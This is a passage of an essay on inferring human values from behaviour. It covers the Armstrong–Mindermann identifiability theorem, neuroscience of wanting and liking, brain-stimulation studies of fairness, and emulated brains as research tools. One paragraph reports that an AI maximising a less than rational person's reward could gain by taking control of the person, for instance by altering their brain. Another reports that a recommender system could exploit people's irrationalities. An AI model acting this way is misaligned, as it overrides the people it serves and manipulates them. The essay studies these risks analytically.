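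Most people who want to get home take a fairly sensible route, so assuming that they choose well apart from random slips does little harm. The same assumption fails for a smoker who has resolved to quit fifty times and smoked again each time. Random slips wouldn't all go the same way, so anyone who assumes that his only mistakes are random will conclude that he wants to smoke.

Even when a person chooses perfectly, more than one reward function will fit their choices. Some differences between these functions are harmless, since doubling every reward wouldn't change what the person does. Other differences can be resolved with more data. A man who smokes only in his garden might like the cigarettes or the garden, and an experimenter can find out by offering him one without the other. Rerunning an emulation from a saved state would make such tests easy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's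 razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a worse ambiguity, which arises when researchers don't know how rational the person is and can remain however many situations they test.

### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy, π, gives the action that the person takes in each situation. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. Together:

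π = p(R)

The observer in this set-up already knows π completely, as the owner of a flawless emulation would, and wants to find R. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to twelve and having to say what the first one is. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the smoker's policy.

Many of the possible pairs are absurd, but several are explanations that a sensible friend might give:

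| Reading | What he wants | How he pursues it | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | His health, more than cigarettes | Plans well but gives in to cravings | Hide the cigarettes and offer nicotine patches |
| Contented smoker | Cigarettes, and the satisfaction of making resolutions | Chooses well | Leave him alone, and ask his sister to do the same |
| Changing wants | His health on Sunday, a cigarette on Monday | Serves whatever he wants at the time | Decide which day's wishes count, or find a compromise |

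Experiments on the emulation could rule out particular versions of these readings. If he makes resolutions only to please his sister, he won't make them in a simulated world where he has no sister. But if he still makes them there, someone who thinks he is content to smoke can say that he also enjoys feeling resolute. This amended reading fits the new behaviour and still supports leaving him alone.

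A more exact version of the smoker's trouble comes from research on how people discount the future. Standard models assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γ^t for some fixed number γ. People seem to fit hyperbolic discounting better, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with someone who buys a gym membership and then doesn't exercise. Their numbers also work for the smoker. Say that making the resolution costs him 1, refusing the cigarette costs 16, and the later benefit to his health is worth 30, while smoking on as usual scores 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile on Sunday:

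−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

By Monday he has already made the resolution, and the refusal is immediate:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

So he resolves to refuse the cigarette and then smokes it, although the rewards never changed. Skalse and Abate point out that such a person has no single best policy, since Sunday's calculation favours refusing and Monday's favours smoking. They also prove that even an observer who knows how the person discounts, and has unlimited data on the person's behaviour in a given environment, generally can't infer enough about the rewards to work out the best policy.

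Choosing the wrong reading could have serious consequences if the helper is powerful. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system that tries to maximise the reward of a less than fully rational person can gain by taking control of that person's behaviour. A system that accepted the weak-will reading might alter the smoker's brain to remove his desire for cigarettes. Under their definition, this overrides his wishes only if his new behaviour serves his reward function badly, so it would count as a cure if he is weak-willed and as coercion if he is a contented smoker. Researchers who edited a circuit in his emulation and saw him stop smoking would not know whether they had cured or coerced him.

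### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because some absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are about as simple as any pair can be.

All three accounts predict the smoker's behaviour perfectly. In the first, he is a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for doing exactly what he does and 0 for anything else, so his resolution and his smoking were both ideal and he never needs help. In the second, he is a perverse planner who always picks the action with the lowest reward, and his reward is −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. A helper who believed this would try to stop him from doing anything he was about to do. In the third, his reward is zero everywhere and his choices don't depend on it, so he wants nothing and it doesn't matter what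 anyone does to him.

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. If a planner and reward fit the smoker, a program can get his policy from them in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the pair:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

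Here c₁ is the small cost of that step. Now let q be the indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever reward it receives. A program that already has π needs only a few more instructions to build q and a reward of zero:

K(q, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Combining the two gives K(q, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂. This inequality holds for every pair (p, R) that fits the smoker's behaviour, including the true one, so no explanation of his behaviour can be much simpler than the claim that he wants nothing. Similar arguments cover the other two degenerate pairs.

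The shortest program for the smoker's policy may well contain something like a goal, because goals make behaviour easier to describe. An observer who knows that he wants nicotine, for example, can predict that he will walk to a second shop if the first is shut. But the indifferent planner can include that entire program, including the goal, and add only an instruction to ignore the reward function. The description is still short, but it doesn't identify the goal as something he wants.

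Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible reading from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner seek low scores instead of high ones, the behaviour stays the same. The program is only slightly longer, so an observer can't use a preference for simple explanations to determine whether the smoker wants to live or die.

These results depend on a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language with a one-character name for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones. A complete reading would have to specify how large the smoker's mistake is at every moment and why he resists at eleven o'clock but not at three. In an experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger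 for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include such details.

People can still know what others want. Friends regularly judge each other's wishes and weaknesses, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that people couldn't have derived these beliefs from behaviour alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Almost everyone's assumptions rule out the perverse planner. The three readings in the table are harder to choose between, because even people who agree about most things can disagree about which reading is right.

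### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, but an emulation would also show what happened in the smoker's brain when he made the resolution and when he broke it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such evidence could help, and illustrate it with a game of poker. Alice holds cards that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think she will probably lose because he seems so confident. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Anyone who could read the program in Alice's head would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it bet when those chances were high or low.

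This works only if researchers know what the program's variables represent. Brain activity isn't labeled, so they would first have to find the activity that represents value. Neuroscientists have two well-studied candidates.

One of them is the activity of neurons that release dopamine. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice. An unexpected drop of juice produced a burst of activity. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the burst came at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, activity dipped below its normal level. The neurons seemed to report how much better or worse things were than expected. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity, called the reward prediction error:

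δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation onwards, and γ is the discount. If an emulation let researchers measure δ and V at every moment, and they knew γ, they could solve the equation for r. This would give them a reward signal read directly from the brain, which they could not get from behaviour alone. In practice this would be harder, because dopamine neurons don't all respond alike and scientists dispute how much of their activity the equation explains.

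Even with a perfect measurement, r might not be what the smoker values. Nicotine acts directly on dopamine neurons, so his brain can register a cigarette as better than expected whether or not he gets anything he cares about. The measurement would help explain how he came to smoke. But a researcher who treated it as a list of the smoker's values would conclude that he values nicotine very highly, and a friend who believes in his resolution would disagree.

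The other candidate is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. In brain scans, its activity rises with how much a person is willing to pay for something, such as a snack, a trinket or a gamble. People with damage there make less consistent choices. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters choosing between foods. Activity in this region reflected both how healthy and how tasty the food was in dieters who controlled themselves, but only the taste in those who didn't.

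A similar scan of the smoker might show that his health affected the signal on Sunday but not on Monday, which would suggest reminding him of his health at the right moment. But researchers identified this signal by matching brain activity to what people chose or offered to pay, so it can't by itself show that a choice was mistaken. If the signal favours the cigarette on Monday, he may have forgotten what he values or changed his mind.

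### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has shown that it is possible to want something without liking it. He measures liking by facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar was placed in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for a sweet reward without showing any more pleasure in it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson argue that addictive drugs make the wanting system more and more sensitive, so that cues such as the smell of smoke can trigger an intense urge for something that gives the person little pleasure.

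This could settle much about the smoker. If his emulation showed strong wanting and almost no liking, the contented-smoker reading would be much less plausible, and a treatment aimed at cravings would make more sense. If the cigarette gave him great pleasure, the weak-will reading would be less obvious. Other recordings might show whether he was thinking of his lungs or his sister when he made the resolution, and whether he weighed the consequences on Monday or lit the cigarette from habit. Researchers could test these conclusions by changing the relevant activity in the emulation and seeing how the behavior changed.

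Researchers with a perfect copy of a person would still have to decide what counts as a value. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will count what the person likes, not what they want. But people also want things that bring little pleasure, such as finishing a difficult book or sitting with a dying parent, and wouldn't want a helper to treat those wishes as symptoms. The same measurement, strong wanting with little liking, might describe a smoker's craving and a mountaineer's ambition. Calling one a fault in the planner and the other part of the reward requires a normative assumption, as does ranking the person's judgement on Sunday above their judgement on Monday.

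Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, suggest a more modest use for such findings. Neuroscience could give an AI system a better first guess about human goals, so the system would need fewer examples of human behavior to refine it. This seems a realistic use of internal data, although the first guess would already depend on someone's view of which brain signals matter.

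An emulation also poses a danger because it would give its owner the smoker's complete policy, including every situation in which his resolve fails, before anyone had worked out what he values. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, model a recommendation system that knows different amounts about people's biases, behaviour and values. They conclude that it is more dangerous for such a system to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can then exploit them without giving them anything they want. A tobacco company could make good use of the smoker's emulation without ever learning whether he wanted to quit.

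### Armstrong's later proposals

Armstrong responded to his theorem by looking for assumptions that people might be willing to build in. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a plan in which an AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining the results.

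The plan starts from partial preferences, comparisons a person makes in his head between two situations that differ in one respect. The smoker might think that a cigarette would be pleasant now, or that he doesn't want to end up coughing like his father. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly he holds it. He also has preferences about his preferences, such as a wish that he didn't want to smoke, and these raise or lower the weights of the others. The AI system would group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up into a single utility function, which scores every way the world might go.

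The system would ask the smoker short hypothetical questions to find preferences that he has but isn't thinking about. Armstrong worries that the questions could create or change preferences. Restoring an emulation's saved state before each question would stop one answer from influencing the next, but the wording researchers choose could still affect each answer.

Armstrong treats his starting point as a normative assumption. Nothing in the brain requires anyone to count these mental comparisons as the smoker's preferences, but he does so because that seems close to what people mean by the word. The theorem doesn't exclude this approach, since the comparisons take place inside the brain and are not just patterns in behaviour. Some critics reply that this leaves no "actual" preferences to check the result against. Armstrong hopes that many ways of combining preferences would avoid disaster,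 since almost everyone has a strong preference against, say, the death of everyone. That is plausible, but it doesn't help much with the smoker. Whether he should quit depends on how much a mild wish to be different counts against a strong craving, and Armstrong's method allows the craving to win.

Armstrong's more recent work concerns what happens to values when the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, discusses how to safely extend a concept or goal defined in one context to a more general one. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use the term "value splintering" for cases where a goal stops making sense because the concepts behind it have broken down. Emulation itself could cause this. The smoker resolved to quit because cigarettes damage his lungs, but his emulation has no lungs unless somebody simulates them. If the emulated man learns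 this and happily keeps smoking, he may have abandoned a value or he may be applying it correctly to his new situation. Because the original man still has lungs, the emulated man's choice might be of little use to him.

### Whose brain?

Even a correct account of the smoker's values would describe only one man, and perhaps only one moment in his life. A scan taken on Sunday evening would capture him determined to quit, and one taken the next afternoon would capture him enjoying a cigarette. Researchers could run the Sunday emulation forward to Monday, but if they asked both versions what they really want, they might get different answers, both sincere. Even the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

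People differ much more from one another. Edmond Awad and colleagues ran a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare the young over the old, but the preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, China and several Muslim-majority states. Visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries exactly, but a single brain from any one country would not have shown this variation.

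Cultures also differ in how they interpret behaviour, which matters because someone has to decide which of the smoker's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans explained the same behaviour more by a person's character and Indians more by the circumstances. An American researcher might therefore attribute the smoking to weak will, while an Indian researcher might ask who had offered the cigarette. Even within one culture, people disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of the smoker's values would therefore partly reflect the background of whoever wrote it. Scanning more volunteers wouldn't remove this influence if the same few researchers interpreted all the scans.

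Some values may also be hard to express as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values. The smoker may regard quitting as a matter of self-respect, or as something he owes his children. Ranking "not smoking" above "smoking" leaves out these reasons, and someone from another culture might give the same ranking because of a religious rule.

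If researchers did scan many people and settle what each of them wanted, they would still have to combine the results. An obvious method is to weight each preference by its strength and add them all up. One argument against this, which Armstrong notes in *combining individual preference utility functions*, is that many preferences concern how other people live. A smoker's sister, for example, may want him to stop more than he wants to continue. If such preferences count in full, those of enough relatives could outweigh his own about whether he smokes. Excluding all preferences about other people's lives would prevent this, but it would also leave out his sister's wish that he live a long life.

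## What could emulated brains show about why people cooperate or come into conflict?

The smoker's sister might want him to quit because she loves him, because they are saving for a house together, because she promised their mother to look after him, or because their landlord fines tenants who smoke. She would nag him in much the same way in each case, but different events would make her stop. If the landlord dropped the fines, a sister who cared only about the fines would stop nagging.

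These motives correspond to different kinds of human-human alignment. People act for one another because they care about the other person's welfare, because they share a goal, because they are loyal to a person, group or promise, or because incentives and institutions make them comply. Full human-human alignment requires that a person be free to do otherwise, so compliance under threat is at best a substitute. But an observer may be unable to tell the two apart until the threat goes away.

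| Kind | Success | Failure | What could turn one into the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | A father gets up at night to feed his baby | A father lets his baby go hungry | He stops minding that the baby cries |
| Shared goals | Two rebel groups fight the same dictator | They fight each other once he has fallen | They no longer have a common enemy |
| Loyalty | A treasurer guards a club's money although nobody checks the accounts | A treasurer embezzles it | She comes to feel that the club has wronged her |
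| Compliance | A president who loses an election leaves because the courts would remove him | A president who controls the courts stays on as a tyrant | The penalty disappears |

Real cases are usually mixed. The president who leaves office may fear the courts, respect the constitution, or both, and nobody can be sure which while the courts are strong. The kinds may also have different causes in the brain. The parenting neurons in a mouse's hypothalamus help explain why a mother looks after her pups, but they may have nothing to do with a treasurer's honesty.

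### The ultimatum game

Many experiments on fairness in living human brains use small sums of money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But according to the review *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types*, proposers usually offer about half, whatever the sum, and responders reject offers of less than a fifth of the sum more than half the time.

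Rejecting an offer is an odd sort of cooperation because both players lose money. But if proposers expect responders to reject stingy offers, even a selfish proposer has a reason to be fair.

Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for the part of the brain that lets people turn down money for the sake of fairness. They recruited 52 people as responders in games with 20 Swiss francs at stake. Before playing, each person received fifteen minutes of either magnetic pulses, which temporarily suppress the brain area beneath the coil, or a sham treatment. Nineteen people received the pulses over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that helps with self-control, 17 received them over the same area on the left, and 16 received the sham treatment.

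The lowest offer was 4 francs, which left the proposer with 16. People accepted it 9.3 per cent of the time after the sham treatment, 14.7 per cent after stimulation on the left and 44.7 per cent after stimulation on the right. In the right-side group, 37 per cent of people accepted every unfair offer, which nobody in the other groups did. All three groups rated the offer as equally unfair, so stimulation on the right left people's judgement of fairness intact but made them less willing to give up 4 francs by rejecting an unfair offer.

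Each person also played ten games in which a computer chose the offer at random. In these games, people accepted 4 francs about two-thirds of the time, and the stimulation made no significant difference. This suggests that the stimulation weakened people's readiness to punish someone for an unfair choice but had little effect on their dislike of unequal outcomes.

Knoch and colleagues conclude that the area helps people hold back selfish impulses so that they can act on their idea of fairness. The sociopaths Byrnes describes also know what is right without acting on it, and in this study a magnetic coil produced a mild form of the same problem in ordinary people for a few minutes. However, the groups were small, and the difference between the right and left sides was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

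### Later experiments

Other researchers have reproduced the main result but found less support for Knoch's explanation. Speitel, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2019), in *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders*, inhibited the same area with a weak electric current, had people play both roles, and analysed data from 64 people. Responders accepted an average of 5.7 of ten offers with the inhibiting current, compared with 4.2 after a sham treatment, and their judgements of fairness again stayed the same. But the current didn't change people's offers as proposers. If the area helped people to follow fairness norms in general, inhibiting it should have made them stingier.

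In a separate experiment with 67 people, the same team inhibited the right temporoparietal junction, a region active when people take someone else's perspective. Proposers then kept 5.3 of ten units, compared with 5.9 after sham stimulation. Speitel and colleagues think the current made it harder for people to distinguish the other player's interests from their own, so they defaulted to an equal split. If so, these proposers made fairer offers because they understood the other player less well.

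In *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Brüne, Scheele and colleagues (2012) had twenty people watch one player divide money unfairly with another, with the option of paying to punish the offender. Knoch's explanation predicts that they would spend less on punishment after stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but they spent slightly more, 1.30 units against 1.14 after the sham. The difference became significant only when the team accounted for each person's empathy.

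Two other findings also suggest that the impulse is sometimes to punish, and that not punishing takes restraint. Speitel and colleagues cite an experiment in which drunk people rejected more unfair offers than sober people did. In *“An Eye for an Eye”?*, surprisingly many people who had received unfair offers later treated the same proposers fairly, and their right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was active when they did.

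In *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward*, Micheli, Negrini and colleagues (2022) set out to separate these explanations, and registered their predictions in advance. Thirty-three people each attended three sessions, one with stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one with stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with a sham treatment. In each session they made 140 decisions about whether to punish or reward someone who had divided money greedily or generously. They made some decisions as the person who received the money and others as an onlooker, and only some decisions cost them money.

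After stimulation on the right, both recipients and onlookers punished greed less when they had to pay for it. That fits Knoch's explanation and contradicts Brüne's result. But recipients also punished less when punishing was free and they had no selfish temptation to resist. People also gave larger rewards when rewarding was free, which none of the team's theories had predicted. Micheli and colleagues suggest that people see a very generous gift as kinder than an equal split but less fair, so someone who cares less about fairness might reward kindness more. They devised this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. Their main analysis left out eight people who seldom punished or rewarded anyone, but most results held when the team included them.

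Brain stimulation usually has small effects on social behaviour. Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues (2021), in *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, combined 29 experiments that applied direct current to the brain to change how people helped, shared, trusted or empathised. Excitatory currents increased such behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations, and inhibitory currents reduced it by 0.19, though the reduction was only borderline significant (p = 0.051). They found little sign that researchers had left negative results unpublished. However, an experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 215 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.27, and most of the experiments with excitatory currents had between 15 and 35.

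A more recent attempt to make people more altruistic had an even smaller effect. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, used alternating current to synchronise rhythms at the front and back of the brain. People chose the more altruistic of two ways to divide money 16 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent after a sham treatment and 14 per cent with a different rhythm. The reported p-values are about 0.03, but the estimates and standard errors beside them suggest that the tests were one-sided. The more common two-sided tests would miss the usual 0.05 threshold, so the effect may not be real.

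### Psychopathy and power

Research on psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, offers one way to reconcile the conflicting results. Brüne and colleagues describe two brain-scan studies. In one, members of the public with low psychopathy scores showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than high scorers did when choosing not to cooperate. In the other, psychopathic people showed increased activity there when they considered personal moral dilemmas. Brüne and colleagues infer that people rely on this area to act against their usual inclinations, as when a callous person behaves well or a kind person behaves selfishly.

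If so, suppressing the area should make some people more selfish and others less selfish, and the average result of a small study would depend on who volunteered. But a scan shows only that activity accompanied a choice, and callous people differ from others in many ways besides callousness.

People can also punish unfairness equally often for opposite reasons. Brüne and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, punished unfairness about as much as healthy people did. Healthy people who punished more tended to be more agreeable, while patients who punished more tended to be more manipulative. *Cooperative decision-making in borderline personality disorder* combines four ultimatum-game studies and finds no significant difference between the two groups in how often they rejected offers, so someone who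 looked only at rejections would miss any difference in motive.

Economists can study power on a small scale by changing who can punish whom. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* contrasts the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps the money. Because the responder can no longer punish an unfair offer, the proposer loses a selfish reason to be fair.

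One experiment in the review by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the brain treats voluntary fairness and fairness under threat differently. When researchers excited the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, people followed a fairness norm more if the other player could punish them, but less if compliance was voluntary. The effects were large, at 1.64 and −1.10 standard deviations, though each group had only about twenty people. This is some evidence for treating compliance under threat as a separate kind of alignment.

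Players in these games control a few francs for a few minutes, which is far less power than a tyrant has. No experimenter can choose presidents at random, and people who seek power and get it probably differ from those who don't, so studying actual rulers can't easily show how power changed them.

### Karnofsky's argument for copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks copying people would remove this kind of obstacle. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he writes that the social sciences have advanced much less impressively than physics or biology, perhaps mainly because social scientists can rarely run true experiments and make clean comparisons.

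His example is meditation. People who meditate differ in other ways from people who don't, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of meditating. Researchers could assign people at random, but such trials are expensive, need many participants and usually give ambiguous results. A digital person (roughly, an emulated person) could make a copy that meditated for several years, perhaps at high speed, and see how it turned out. Social scientists could look for patterns among many people who had done this, or pay people to make copies that tried different schools, cities and ways of life.

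He also suggests a test relevant to conflict, in which copies of one person hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or gender. If the copies reached different conclusions, the person would have evidence that a speaker's apparent race or gender affected their judgement.

Karnofsky is right about the central advantage. A living person can take only one path, so nobody observes what the other would have done to them. A copy could take the other path, and researchers could compare the results. But he assumes that digital people react just as we do, which researchers would first have to establish. His volunteers might also be unusual, since people who send a copy off to meditate for years probably expect to enjoy it.

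The chance to undo an experiment could change the result too. In a footnote to the same essay, Karnofsky imagines experimenters paying New Yorkers to make copies that move to Chicago. A copy that regretted moving could choose to be replaced by a copy of the New York version. A copy with that option might put less effort into making friends in Chicago than a person who had sold their apartment.

Interest in using emulations this way has not yet produced much of a research plan. Rao reports that participants at the 2024 Berkeley workshop listed studying prosocial brain mechanisms among the benefits of high-fidelity emulation. But the group working on the neuroscience of prosociality proposed a project with artificial agents rather than emulated brains.

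### A quarrel, a circuit and a treasurer

Suppose two emulated people, a brother and sister, are dividing their mother's estate. He tells her that she has always taken whatever she wanted, and the talks collapse. The experimenters restore both emulations to the moment before the remark and have him say instead that he knows she did most of the nursing. They run each version many times with fresh random noise. They also run a control in which he mentions the weather, because any change of words will alter something. Both siblings have to be emulations so that the experimenters can reset them.

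If the talks usually succeed after the kind remark, the logs would show where the sister's brain activity first differed between the versions and which differences lasted. To find out which differences affected the outcome, the experimenters could copy the activity of one circuit from a friendly run into a hostile one. If she then made a generous offer in spite of the insult, that circuit would probably be part of the explanation. But the copied activity would have to fit the rest of her brain's state, or she might become confused.

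A second experiment would alter a circuit in one party. Researchers could start by repeating Knoch's experiment to check that suppressing the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex makes an emulated responder accept low offers while still calling them unfair. But most people in Knoch's right-side group did not accept every unfair offer, so one emulation that kept rejecting them would prove little. The best check would use volunteers who had undergone the stimulation before their brain scans, so that researchers could compare each emulation with the person it was copied from.

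A magnetic coil suppresses a whole patch of cortex, which also affects other regions. Baumgartner, Knoch and colleagues (2011), in *Dorsolateral and ventromedial prefrontal cortex orchestrate normative choice*, used this kind of stimulation to make people temporarily less willing to pay for fairness. Brüne and colleagues report that it changed the stimulated area's connectivity with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whose activity rises with how much people will pay for things, but not with the insula, which helps to process emotions. In an emulation, researchers could do what a coil can't and weaken only the connection with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, to see whether that was enough to reduce the emulated person's willingness to pay for fairness.

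Researchers could also use emulations to test whether some people accept low offers because they can't keep the alternatives in mind. This may be the case because Brüne's volunteers did worse at remembering strings of digits after the stimulation. If an edit that impaired only this kind of memory had the same effect on accepting offers, Knoch's result would be less about selfishness than it seems.

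Editing only one party would also show how one person's change affects another. A proposer who faces an edited responder may learn over twenty rounds that the responder will accept as little as 4 francs. The experimenters could then pair him with an unedited responder and see how long he keeps making low offers.

The club treasurer could help show how power affects people. Copies of her would each run the club for a year, some with sole control of the money and others needing a colleague's signature. Half of each group would face an audit. If she is honest only because of the audit, the copies with sole control and no audit should start to steal. If she is loyal, they should leave the money alone unless the club does something to lose her loyalty.

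Suppose a copy working as treasurer, with sole control and no audit, begins stealing in the ninth month. Power may have changed her, or she may have been waiting until it felt safe. Experimenters could take her saved states from before the year began and from the end of the eighth month, when she was still honest, and give both the same chance to steal safely. If only the later copy stole, her time as treasurer had changed her, but if both did, she had been willing all along. Experimenters could also test copies who had spent the eight months with a co-signing colleague, to see whether the change came from power or just from eight months in the job.

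These designs work only if emulated people believe their situation is real. Speitel and colleagues dropped three people from one experiment because they had guessed they were playing against a computer. An emulated treasurer who knew she was an emulation would have better reasons to be suspicious than any living volunteer, and she might stay honest because she thought someone was watching.

### How many people, and how many reruns?

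Some invented numbers show how much copying could save. Suppose that people divide a sum with a stranger, and researchers want to know whether a friendly remark raises the share they give by 10 percentage points. In an ordinary experiment, one group hears the remark and another doesn't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

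n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

people, where δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the shares vary. If σ is 25 points, then n is 15.7 × 625 / 100, or about 98 people per group.

Now suppose the researchers rerun one emulated woman from one saved state. Her choices vary only because of noise, with a standard deviation of, say, 5 points. The formula gives 15.7 × 25 / 100, or about 4 reruns of each version. It slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are this small, so five or six would be safer. That makes about a dozen runs in total, compared with 196 people.

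Those runs would show only how the friendly remark affects one woman at one moment. If the remark adds 10 points on average, and its effects across people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about a quarter of people would give less after hearing it, and she might be one of them.

To learn about people in general, the researchers would rerun each person's emulation enough times to measure the effect on that person, then count each person once. Because each person serves as their own comparison, the multiplier halves to about 7.85, and the researchers need 7.85 × 225 / 100, or about 18 people. This is far fewer than 196, but nobody can yet emulate a person, while a psychologist can already recruit 196 living volunteers.

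Researchers can get part of this benefit without emulation. Micheli and colleagues tested every person under all three treatments, so they also compared each person with themselves. This worked because the stimulation wears off in about an hour and they left at least four days between sessions. But people remember an insult for longer than that, so emulation would help most in experiments where the first trial would distort the results of the second.

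Reruns also can't correct a fault in the emulation. If the model exaggerates everyone's response to kindness by 8 points, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. With a thousand runs of each version, researchers could detect an effect as small as about 0.6 points, so almost any change of wording might produce a statistically significant result too small to matter in practice.

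### When copies cooperate with each other

Using copies of one good emulation for every role in an experiment could mislead researchers, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player scores more by betraying, whatever the other player does.

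Two copies started from the same saved state in identical rooms, with the same inputs and random numbers, must make the same choice, so they will score either 3 each or 1 each. A copy who understood this might cooperate out of pure self-interest. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be rational, since her choice doesn't cause the other copy's. Either way, her cooperation wouldn't be evidence that she cares about anyone else or would keep a promise to a stranger.

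Giving the two copies different noise allows them to make different choices, but they still have the same character. If a woman cooperates in nine runs out of ten, and the noise in the two copies is independent, both will cooperate in 81 per cent of games, both will betray in 1 per cent, and one will betray the other in the remaining 18 per cent. The researchers would learn how consistent she is, but not how she treats people with a different character.

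Copies of the same person also become less alike as their experiences differ. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person*, Karnofsky describes a temporary copy that helps a permanent version of the same person, and discusses the worry that this is unfair to the copy. The two would start with the same memories and love the same children, so they would share more goals than almost any two people alive. But their interests might still conflict, for example if both wanted to live with the same husband. Copies could therefore be useful for studying how long people keep shared goals when their interests conflict, because experimenters could decide how much the two had in common. Researchers would have to emulate different people to learn how strangers treat one another.

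### Wars and institutions

Even a hundred emulations of different people might not explain a war. A leader who wants peace may still attack because he expects the other side to attack first. His expectation depends on the other side's weapons, what happened in the last war and what his generals tell him. An emulation of him would contain his memories of the last war, but not the failed harvest that has made his neighbours desperate. Small differences in circumstances may matter even in the laboratory. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, stimulation increased altruism specifically when people had less money than their partners.

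Institutions cause similar difficulties. Whether a treasurer steals may depend less on her character than on whether the club requires two signatures on a cheque. If most officials take bribes in one country and few do in the country next door, differences between their brains are probably not the main reason. Researchers could test this by placing copies of one official in simulations of both countries. But they would have to decide what each country pays its officials, how many colleagues already take bribes, and how often the police catch those who do. If they set the risk of getting caught too high in both simulations, both copies would look honest.

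## Can models trained on people's behaviour stand in for emulated brains?

Nobody can yet run the experiment with the quarrelling brother and sister, because it needs two emulated people. Researchers can imitate it easily by asking a language model to answer as each sibling would. They can rewind the conversation, change the insult to a compliment and repeat it a thousand times. The results are useful only if the model behaves as the real siblings would.

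Models trained on a person's behaviour are a weak form of low-fidelity emulation, because they usually learn only from the person's answers to questions. A stronger form would also learn from recordings of the person's brain. The behavioural models are still the only copies of particular people that anyone can use today to test values and cooperation, and several large studies have measured how well they perform.

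### A thousand interviews

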